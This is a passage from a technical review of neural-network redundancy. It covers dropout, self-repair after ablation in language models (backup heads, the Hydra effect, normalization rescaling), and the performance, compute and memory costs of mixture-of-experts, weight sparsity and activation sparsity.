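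Neurons can also share a function by each contributing part of it. Dropout usually divides the surviving activations by 1 − *p*, which keeps their total correct on average, but the total still varies depending on which neurons are dropped. If one neuron contributes 1, the average squared error from this variation is *p*/(1 − *p*), or about 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1. If ten neurons contribute 0.1 each, the error is about 0.011. Dropout acts here like a penalty on squared contributions, which is lowest when many neurons each contribute a little.

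There is also an argument that dropout should make neurons more specialized. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trace this argument to the 2012 paper that introduced dropout. Without dropout, neurons can co-adapt, becoming useful only in combination with particular other neurons. With dropout, any of those other neurons may be missing, so each neuron has to be more useful alone. For example, a later layer can recover *x* by adding the activities of two neurons, *x* + *y* and *x* − *y*. If one of them drops out, the result contains as much *y* as *x*. If *x* and *y* have separate neurons, losing the neuron for *y* doesn't affect *x*.

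However, losing the neuron for *x* then removes *x* completely. If the readout is linear, and *x* and *y* are independent and vary equally, the average squared error from dropout is the same for both pairs of neurons. Dropout favours neither code in this simple case, so we can't tell from these arguments alone what it does in a real network.

### Experiments on networks trained with dropout

Early experiments suggested that dropout makes neurons more selective. In their 2014 paper on dropout, Srivastava and colleagues trained a network with 256 hidden neurons to reproduce images of handwritten digits. Without dropout, individual neurons didn't seem to detect anything meaningful. With a dropout rate of 0.5, many detected edges, strokes or spots, and fewer neurons were strongly active. The researchers judged the features by eye and did not test whether the network depended on any one of them.

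In 2018, Gale, Martin and Bowers found a similar trend in small networks trained on artificial data. The number of neurons whose activity separated one category from all the others increased with the dropout rate. The researchers suggested that such neurons might help a network cope with noise. Filan and colleagues found that the weights of small image networks were also more clustered when the networks were trained with dropout. This result concerns the networks' wiring rather than the clusters' functions.

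None of these results shows that a network depends on any one selective neuron, because several neurons may respond to the same thing.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) tested how dropout affects a network's dependence on its neurons. They trained networks with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 to classify handwritten digits, some with correct labels and others with random labels, which a network can only memorize. They then ablated more and more neurons in random order.

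Every network kept nearly all its training accuracy until the share of ablated neurons reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that point, accuracy fell much faster in the networks trained on random labels than in those trained on correct labels. Morcos and colleagues suggest that a network that memorizes its training data develops only enough copies of a function to withstand the dropout used in training. If three neurons each held a copy, ablating 10% of neurons at random would remove all three about one time in a thousand, but ablating half would remove them about one time in eight. The results fit this explanation but don't identify the copies.

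Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective neurons matter more to a network. They measured a neuron's class selectivity as

selectivity = (*μ*max − *μ*other) / (*μ*max + *μ*other)

where *μ*max is its average activity for the class that excites it most and *μ*other is its average for the remaining classes. A neuron that is active for only one class scores 1. In the digit networks, selectivity had a correlation of only 0.095 with the damage from ablating a neuron. In networks that classified small colour photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating selective units tended to do *less* damage.

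The ablations set activity to zero because replacing it with its average did more damage in these networks, which shows that using the average is not always less damaging.

Redundancy might explain why selective neurons seemed unimportant. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that another study had also found them unimportant when ablating single neurons, but that ablating several at once suggested selectivity was beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos instead trained networks with a penalty on selectivity, and found that networks didn't need to learn class selectivity and that learning it sometimes impaired them.

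*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity is important during the first passes through the training data. A selective neuron could therefore help a network learn but become dispensable later, and ablating the finished network would not reveal its earlier role.

### Dropout in current language models

Developers now generally train large language models without dropout. GPT-2, BERT and T5, from 2018 to 2020, used a dropout rate of 0.1. Hillier, Guertler and colleagues (2024) note in *STLM Engineering Report* that Llama 2 used none. Dropout's main purpose is to prevent overfitting, in which a network does well on its training data but poorly on new data. A model that processes most of its training text only once has little chance to overfit.

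Dropout can still help when training repeats a small dataset. Hillier and colleagues trained models with fewer than 100 million parameters on Simple English Wikipedia, and a dropout rate of 0.1 lowered perplexity from 2.26 to 1.88. On a larger collection of web text, the same rate raised perplexity from 2.29 to 2.34. Using dropout early and gradually reducing it to zero lowered perplexity slightly, to 2.26.

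Liu and colleagues found no such benefit in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters trained for a single pass over their text. Models trained without dropout performed best, and using dropout for only the first 35% of training also reduced performance.

Liu and colleagues also tested how easily they could change facts stored in BERT models. MEND, a method that adjusts the weights, worked more often on models trained without dropout. A method that edits the model's activity worked equally well whether or not the model was trained with dropout. They suggest that dropout makes a model store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change more of the model. They did not look for the copies directly, and the difference between the editing methods may have other explanations.

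Ablating parts of a model trained without dropout often does much less damage than one would expect from their contributions, which suggests that dropout is not the main cause of redundancy.

### Comparing a part's contribution with the damage from removing it

Each attention layer and MLP layer in a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, and the model converts the final sum into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate a layer's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct token when the rest of the model is held fixed.

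Researchers can also ablate the layer, run the rest of the model normally and measure how much the logit changes. This change is the layer's total effect, which includes the responses of later layers. If later layers needed the missing output, the total effect should be at least as large as the direct effect, but self-repair makes it smaller. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of the parallel units inside an attention layer, with a direct effect of 0.5. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

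McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the direct and total effects of every layer in a 7-billion-parameter model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as ones asking which sport an athlete plays. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with its output on other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the direct effect was larger than the total effect.

Ablating one attention layer often made a later attention layer contribute more to the model's preferred answer. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off. Late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the preferred answer, but they lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted that answer was ablated. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

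The balance between the two mechanisms depended on depth. Later layers' responses were most predictable when the researchers ablated layer 23 of 32. Nearly all the compensation there came from the MLP layers, so it was mostly because these layers suppressed the answer less, rather than because another attention layer took over the ablated layer's role.

The model was trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair. Kevin Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the cause when they found backup heads in GPT-2 Small, and it might still contribute in that model. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training itself occasionally disrupts parts of the network, which favors networks that can work without those parts. They call this "natural dropout" but did not test it.

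### Rescaling and small groups of neurons

Rushing and Nanda studied single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several sizes and families, but it was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. Ablating a helpful head sometimes even raised the correct token's logit.

One cause is the normalization before the model's final scores, which divides the residual stream by a number *S* proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the new divisor *S*′ is smaller and everything that remains becomes larger. If no other part of the model responds, the change in the logit is

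(*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, instead of −0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, although no other part of the network has taken over its function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling compensates on average for around 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity whenever repair is incomplete. They limited each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, and treat the result as a rough indication.

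Small groups of MLP neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In one test on a Llama-7B layer with 11,008 neurons, on more than 40% of the selected tokens, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of a head's direct effect.

The neurons that compensate most differ from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, no single neuron was among the top ten for more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, and these changes partly cancelled each other out, so Rushing and Nanda do not give the overall share of self-repair due to this mechanism.

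They also discuss a possible reason for self-repair, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves the current guess about the next token. If one head fails to do a necessary task, a later head can detect that it remains undone and do it. Some heads that act as backups on one task do the same kind of work directly on other text, which supports this idea. But later heads don't seem to compensate in the same way for heads that handle very common operations, such as copying the previous token's identity.

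### Backups that are already working

The best-known backups help GPT-2 Small complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, called name movers, help the model choose "Mary" over "John". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three reduces the difference between the two names' logits only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct effect of eight backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

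To check that the backups cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their original outputs. The difference between the names' logits fell by a further 0.57.

They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant unit in an intact model. The backup becomes active only when another unit fails, so until then both have zero activity and ablating either one has no effect. To distinguish them, one has to remove the main unit first and then measure whether ablating the possible backup does more damage than it did in the intact model.

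This method scored 0.941 at identifying the eight backups, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect identification scores 1. The best method based only on the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to about 0.40, so the method was detecting backups for the original three heads in particular. Across four other groups of tests, the rankings agreed with measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was weak, about 0.12.

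In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that much apparent self-repair involves no change in how the compensating units work. They studied four language models deciding whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the measured effect on the answer. The researchers varied these neurons' signal in steps, from its normal value to the value it would have for the opposite answer, and measured how other units responded.

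They describe another unit's contribution to the correct answer as *c* + *γλ*. The signal *λ* is 1 in the intact model, 0 when it favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the opposite answer. If *c* is 1 and *γ* is −3, the unit contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 when the signal is neutral. A researcher who only compares the intact model with the ablated one might conclude that the unit has changed its behaviour to compensate for the ablation, even though the same formula gives both values.

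Of the 81 units Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and in 52 the unit's contribution increased as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to responses at three signal strengths also predicted responses at intermediate strengths fairly well. But they chose units whose outputs promoted or suppressed words related to truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for other units or tasks.

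The two accounts are partly compatible. GPT-2 Small's backup heads already contributed positively before the ablation, and their response grew as Gong and colleagues removed more name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the same circuit followed a line with a negative slope. Both results suggest that the heads respond gradually rather than switching on suddenly, but the remaining three may work differently.

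In the true-or-false task, rescaling by the final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate of 30%. Both figures may be right, because removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's signal with the opposite one does not necessarily shorten it.

### Repair in larger models

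Several mechanisms can contribute to self-repair at once. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated the ten most important name-retrieving heads in GPT-2 XL, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logits. About 0.32 came from heads that normally suppress the answer but did so less after the ablation, 0.51 from the combined response of other heads and MLP layers, and the remaining 0.14 from the final normalization.

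They then compared six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. For each model, they estimated the effect of removing heads whose direct effects added up to 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters recovered fully, and its preference for the right name rose by 0.05 logits. In the model with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 of the 0.5 logits was not recovered.

Part of the reason is that the smaller model had more suppression to release. Two suppressing heads normally subtracted about 1.1 logits from the smaller model's preference for the right name, compared with 0.2 in the largest model. The largest model still had useful backups. In a related test, preventing selected heads from adjusting increased the damage by about 0.30 logits. But its other heads together restored little, perhaps because some of their changes cancelled out.

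This result covers only one task, but it means that the same ablation score can indicate different amounts of specialization in models of different sizes. A head could make the same direct contribution in two models but appear much more important in the larger one, because the larger model repairs less of the damage.

Some compensation may come from corrections that layers make all the time. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other's outputs in five of seven model families. The next layer opposed a layer's output more when that output was strengthened, and sometimes added something similar when it was removed, which looks like self-repair.

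These corrections develop during training. In one model they were absent after 5% of training and visible by 21%. They did not occur in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that the dropout blocks in those architectures might be why. But a dropout block has no effect if its rate is zero, and the model families also differ in other ways. GPT-2 has backup heads but not these corrections, so the corrections can't be the only cause of self-repair.

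### Redundancy in sparse and mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models can often lose experts with little damage, though this alone doesn't show that other experts respond to the removal. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) ablated experts in one layer of OLMoE at a time and measured the next-token loss. OLMoE has 16 layers, and in those they tested among the first ten, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083. A rise of 0.083 is equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 8%.

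The last layer was much more sensitive. Removing two of its experts raised the loss by 0.155, and removing seven raised it by 0.431, equivalent to lowering the correct token's probability by about 35%.

Engmann and colleagues attribute the small losses in earlier layers to redundancy, but each early expert may contribute little to begin with. Ablating one expert changed its layer's output about 41 times as much in the last layer as in the first. That comparison is uncertain, because a small change may matter more in an early layer, where the residual stream can be smaller. To distinguish redundancy from self-repair, researchers would have to measure how later experts and layers change after the ablation.

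In the same experiment, Engmann and colleagues tested whether four common statistics, including how often the router chose an expert and how large its output was, predicted the damage from removing that expert. None did so reliably in any of three models. An expert may therefore run often on one subject without being the only one that can handle it.

Redundancy also appears in larger systems. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that losing up to 1/32 of its experts has no substantial effect on DeepSeek V3, but losing more does. Load balancing may add to this redundancy, since *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) found that the standard balancing loss made experts more redundant, mostly early in training.

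Patrawala and colleagues leave open whether neighbouring layers correct each other in mixture-of-experts models. In weight-sparse models, ablating whole circuits severely harmed performance on the tasks that Gao and colleagues tested, so any self-repair was far from complete. But Gao and colleagues did not compare direct and total effects, so their experiments can't show whether training with sparse weights reduces self-repair.

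### When ablation gives the wrong answer about specialization

A unit can have a function even if ablating it has little effect. The three name mover heads in GPT-2 Small normally contribute much to the final answer, but ablating them barely changes it because backup heads compensate. A better test is to remove the backups as well, or to hold later units at their original outputs.

However, the direct effect is not always a better measure than ablation. In the example of a head that adds 1 to a logit and a neuron that subtracts 0.7 in response, the head's direct effect is 1, but its contribution to the final logit is only 0.3, which ablation measures correctly. A large gap between the two measures is a reason to look for the later units that cause it, not to discard either measure.

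Self-repair can also make a unit look *more* specialized than it is. Suppose an expert contributes 10 percentage points of accuracy in each of biology and law. If other experts restore 8 points in biology but none in law, ablation lowers biology accuracy by 2 points and law accuracy by 10. The expert looks like a specialist in law, although it contributes equally to both subjects and only the backup differs. Even a double dissociation could arise this way, if a second expert also contributed equally to both subjects but had a backup only for law.

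Conversely, removing a specialized unit may leave the ability intact, as it might with EMO's groups of experts. An ablation test therefore has to remove the backups too. To stop GPT-2 Small from choosing the right name, a researcher would have to remove its eight known backup heads as well as the three name movers, and then check whether any other heads had become important.

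## Measurements of what sparsity costs in performance

Whether a mixture-of-experts model outperforms a dense one depends partly on which resource the comparison holds equal. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, roughly six per active parameter per token. Compute per token is about two operations per active parameter and determines much of the cost of running the finished model. Memory depends on the total number of parameters, including those in experts that a given token doesn't use.

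### One model under three budgets

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares a mixture-of-experts model with a dense model trained on the same 1 trillion tokens. The compute and memory figures below follow from the parameter counts.

| | Mixture of experts | Dense |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 17.5 billion | 6.1 billion |
| Active parameters per token | 0.85 billion | 6.1 billion |
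| Training compute, in operations | 5 × 10²¹ | 37 × 10²¹ |
| Memory for weights of 16 bits each | 35 GB | 12 GB |
| Average test score | 45.5 | 44.0 |

The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better than the dense model with about a seventh of the training compute and a seventh of the compute per token, but it needs 2.9 times as much memory. Only the dense model would fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

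A comparison at equal memory also has to specify the training compute. A dense model with the same memory as the mixture-of-experts model would have 17.5 billion parameters. Trained on the same text, it would probably beat both models, but training it would take about 20 times as much compute as the mixture-of-experts model needed. If it were trained with only as much compute as the mixture-of-experts model, it could process about 49 billion tokens, fewer than three per parameter, and would probably do badly.

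*How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (Brogueira, Treviso and Couceiro, 2026) compares smaller models trained on the same 10 billion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model had about 1 billion parameters, 302 million of them active, and reached a loss of 3.23. A dense model with about the same total, and so 3.3 times as many active parameters, reached 3.10. The sparse model's perplexity was therefore about 14% higher, but the dense model used about 3.3 times as much training compute.

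### Sparser routing at equal training compute

If memory is not a constraint, making routing sparser keeps improving performance over a wide range of sparsity. Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models of different sizes, with different shares of their experts active, under fixed compute budgets. At every budget, the loss fell as routing became sparser. The best sparse models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could train on more tokens with the same compute.

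They summarized the results in a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from a model's size and training:

loss = *a*/*N*^*α* + *b*/*D*^*β* + *c*/(1 − *S*)^*λ* + *d*/((1 − *S*)^*δ* *N*^*γ*) + *e*

*N* is the total number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *S* is the share of experts that stay idle on each token. The first two terms shrink as the model and the amount of training text grow. The third term describes the effect of sparsity alone, and the fourth describes its effect in combination with model size. *e* is the loss that remains however large *N* and *D* become. Abnar and colleagues estimated a negative *λ*, so the third term shrinks as routing becomes sparser.

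Tian and colleagues went further and tested models that used as few as 0.8% of their experts per token. This sparsest setting gave the lowest loss at every compute budget, but the gains diminish as models get sparser. Their formula for how much compute a mixture-of-experts model saves uses the share of active experts plus roughly 1.6 percentage points. Halving the share from 50% to 25% nearly halves this sum, but halving it from 1.6% to 0.8% reduces the sum by only a quarter.

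### An optimum when memory is limited

With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser routing leaves fewer active parameters for each token. Abnar and colleagues found that as routing became sparser, loss fell to a minimum and then rose. The best sparsity was higher for larger models. They contradict themselves about the effect of training compute, writing in their results that more compute favours denser routing and in their summary that it favours sparser routing.

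*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) supports the first version. Its scaling law, fitted to more than 280 training runs, predicts the best number of experts for three common amounts of memory. Each token uses one expert, so a model with one expert is dense.

| Training compute, in operations | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
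| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A sparse model can use scarce compute to process more text, but a dense model, which uses every stored parameter on every token, is better when compute is plentiful and memory is scarce. The predictions for large machines are extrapolations, since the largest model in the experiments had 5 billion parameters and a machine with 640 GB of memory can hold about 320 billion.

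Ludziejewski and colleagues also tested the idea directly with models of 1.1 billion total parameters. At equal training compute, the models with two and four experts reached a lower loss than the dense model and used 36% and 61% less compute per token, respectively.

The most thorough comparison of this kind is by Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*. They first tuned the designs of the sparse and dense models, then varied the share of active parameters while holding total parameters and training compute equal. At 2 billion parameters, sparse models beat the dense one when about 15% to 48% of their parameters were active. The best share was about 20% at both 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

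A constant optimum conflicts with Abnar and colleagues' finding that the best routing is sparser in larger models. Li and colleagues suspect that the larger models in that study were trained too little. This is reasonable, because some had up to 30 billion parameters and a training budget of 10²⁰ operations, enough for a dense model of that size to process only about 0.6 billion tokens. But Li and colleagues trained no models above 7 billion parameters, so the 20% figure may not hold for much larger ones.

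The sparse model at the optimum also needed 4.6 times as many training tokens as the dense one. To make the data equal too, Li and colleagues trained sparse models with several passes over the same text. These models still had a better validation score than dense ones, but their results on knowledge tests were less convincing. The 7-billion-parameter sparse model scored 32.9% on MMLU when trained on fresh text and 24.6%, no better than guessing, when trained on reused text. A dense model with almost twice the training compute scored 31.3%.

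### When hardware sets the limit

All of these studies count arithmetic operations, but developers pay for time on chips. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, combined a scaling law with a model of how fast a cluster of Nvidia B200 chips would train each design. When they counted only operations, they found the same pattern as Abnar and colleagues, with the lowest loss at the sparsest setting their data covered. But on 512 chips, the sparsest design took 1.70 times as long per operation as the densest.

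Sparser models use hardware less efficiently, partly because each expert receives fewer tokens at a time. If a group of chips processes 8,192 tokens together and each token uses two of 96 experts, each expert receives about 171 tokens on average. With 512 experts, it receives 32. Graphics processors are much less efficient at many small multiplications than at a few large ones. Sparser models also send more data between chips, because the experts a token needs may be on different machines.

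Once Sarkar and colleagues included these overheads, the best designs had between 3.7% and 8.5% of their parameters active. The percentage did not steadily rise or fall with training time or the number of chips. For 256 chips and 20 days of training, the best design had 14.5 billion active parameters, 4.4% of its total. A denser design could have carried out more useful operations in the same time, but its predicted loss was higher.

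The prediction for that cluster assumes a training run with about 150 times as much compute as the largest run used to fit the scaling law. As a check, Sarkar and colleagues trained four selected designs with up to 250 billion parameters. The speed model ranked all four correctly. The sparsest design did worse than a smaller model for much of training when the two were compared at equal operations, but it took the lead much earlier when they were compared at equal chip time. The two models' loss curves were close, so this result only modestly supports the predicted ranking.

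Their law resembles Abnar and colleagues', but they estimated a positive *λ*, so the corresponding term rises as routing becomes sparser. The data did not determine this value uniquely, so neither formula is reliable for models much sparser than those tested.

### What developers have chosen

Open models moved quickly towards sparser routing in 2024 and have changed less since. The 2024 figures and most of the 2025 figures come from Pan and colleagues. The Kimi K2 figures come from Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), and the Kimi K3 figures come from Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*.

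| Model | Released | Active parameters | Total parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, larger version | April 2024 | 39 billion | 141 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 32 billion | 1 trillion | 3.2% |
| gpt-oss, larger version | August 2025 | 5.1 billion | 117 billion | 4.4% |
| MiniMax-M2 | October 2025 | 10 billion | 229 billion | 4.4% |
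| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | 3.7% |

Kimi K3 has a slightly larger share of active parameters than Kimi K2, although it runs only 16 of its 896 experts on each token, according to Yicai's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The share of active parameters differs from the share of active experts because attention layers and other parts that run on every token also count as active. Most of the recent models fall in or near the range that Sarkar and colleagues calculated. This doesn't confirm their calculation, because developers also consider the cost of running a model, which the calculation left out.

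At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3 would take up 5.6 terabytes and fill about 32 of the B200 chips in Sarkar and colleagues' cluster. A dense model with the same number of active parameters would fit on two. Li and colleagues point out that the total number of parameters also affects running speed, because chips have to move expert weights from one kind of memory to another. Serving many users at once increases the number of weights that have to be moved. If 128 tokens each chose 16 of the 896 experts at random, together they would need about 90% of the experts.

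### The tasks on which sparsity stops helping

A lower loss on ordinary text doesn't guarantee better performance on every task. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models with 8 to 256 experts on 125 billion tokens each (*Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*). As they added experts, the loss kept falling, and so did errors on TriviaQA, which tests factual recall, and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Performance on school mathematics problems improved at first and then got worse.

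The turning point depended on how much compute the models used per token. Sparser models were better at mathematics too when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were. A separate set of models trained mainly on code showed the same reversal on two programming tests.

Nakamura and colleagues tried two common ways of improving reasoning after the initial training. One was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the other was generating 128 answers to each problem and choosing the most common. Both raised scores, but the sparsest models still did worse than moderately sparse ones.

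They propose two explanations. Reasoning may need more computation on each token, since models with more active experts did better at mathematics even when their training loss was the same. It may also need more training text for each parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at about 20 tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion parameters for 125 billion tokens. Adding experts beyond that point left too little text for each parameter.

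The second explanation fits Tian and colleagues' results. Their sparse model had 57 training tokens per total parameter, and its average scores were higher than the dense model's in mathematics (34.7 to 32.9) and code (39.8 to 36.9). But on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 35.7 to the dense model's 48.0. Training on more text may therefore remove the disadvantage of sparsity on some kinds of reasoning but not all. Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, or 15.5 per parameter, but a ratio measured in small models may not apply to a model that large.

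Reading comprehension may be another exception. Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on it than denser models with the same training loss, while performance on language understanding and world knowledge tasks followed the loss closely. They suspect this is because sparser models use less compute per token. Yet Tian and colleagues' sparse model beat their dense model on both of their reading tests while using only a seventh of the dense model's compute per token.

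### Why scattered zeros save little time

How weight-sparse models compare with dense ones also depends on whether one counts nonzero weights or computation. Gao and colleagues' language models have few nonzero weights but need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as comparable dense ones.

Scaling laws don't capture this problem because they predict a model's loss, not its running time. Abnar and colleagues note that a 2024 study of sparsely connected models by Frantar and colleagues supports a law of the same form for weight sparsity.

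A graphics processor can skip a block of weights only if every weight in it is zero. Suppose 99% of weights are zero, scattered at random, and each block holds 16 × 16 = 256 weights. The chance that a block is all zeros is 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 8%, so the processor must still handle 92% of the blocks. Even if 99.9% of weights are zero, it must handle 23% of the blocks. Cutting the number of nonzero weights by a factor of 1,000 therefore cuts the work by a factor of only about four.

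Scattered zeros also save less memory than their share of the weights, because the computer has to store the positions of the nonzero weights. If a weight and its position take 16 bits each, a matrix with half its weights at zero takes as much memory as a dense one. Some chips can skip zeros in a fixed pattern, such as two in every four weights, but this at most doubles their speed. Mixture-of-experts models avoid most of these problems because their inactive weights form whole experts, which a chip can skip together.

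### The cost of limiting active neurons

Korznikov et al. and inneratom-ai both found that limiting a dense language model to fairly few active neurons can raise its loss by only about 3%. Korznikov et al. estimated that making the layers 2.3 times as wide would offset this increase.

Skipping inactive neurons saves a smaller share of a layer's computing time than the share of neurons that are inactive, because the layer has to compute every neuron's input before it can select the strongest. A layer 2.3 times as wide needs 2.3 times as much computation for that step. In many current models, an MLP layer has three matrices of equal size, two of which come before the selection, so skipping inactive neurons saves at most a third of the layer's computation. If MLP layers account for 65% of a model's computation, the whole model could run at most about 1.3 times as fast. A larger gain would require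 a way to predict, with little computation, which neurons will be active.

Processing many tokens together reduces the saving further. If each token used a random 8% of neurons, 32 tokens would together use about 93%, so the chip would have to read nearly all the weights from memory. Real tokens share more neurons than this, particularly within one document, so the total would be lower.

### Ranking the costs

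Of the three kinds of sparsity, routing sparsity harms performance the least, and at equal training compute it improves performance. Even when chip time is counted, the best models use less than a tenth of their parameters on each token. The main drawbacks are higher memory use and, when training text is limited, weaker mathematics and code. EMO's slightly lower scores on most tests suggest that further restrictions on routing can reduce performance a little.

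Limiting active neurons in a dense model ranks second in performance loss. It raises the loss by a few percent and saves little time on current chips. Weight sparsity reduces performance by far the most at the levels Gao and colleagues used, though setting only half the weights to zero would probably reduce it much less. Sparse connections between modules can't yet be ranked with the others because researchers have measured their effect on performance only in small networks.
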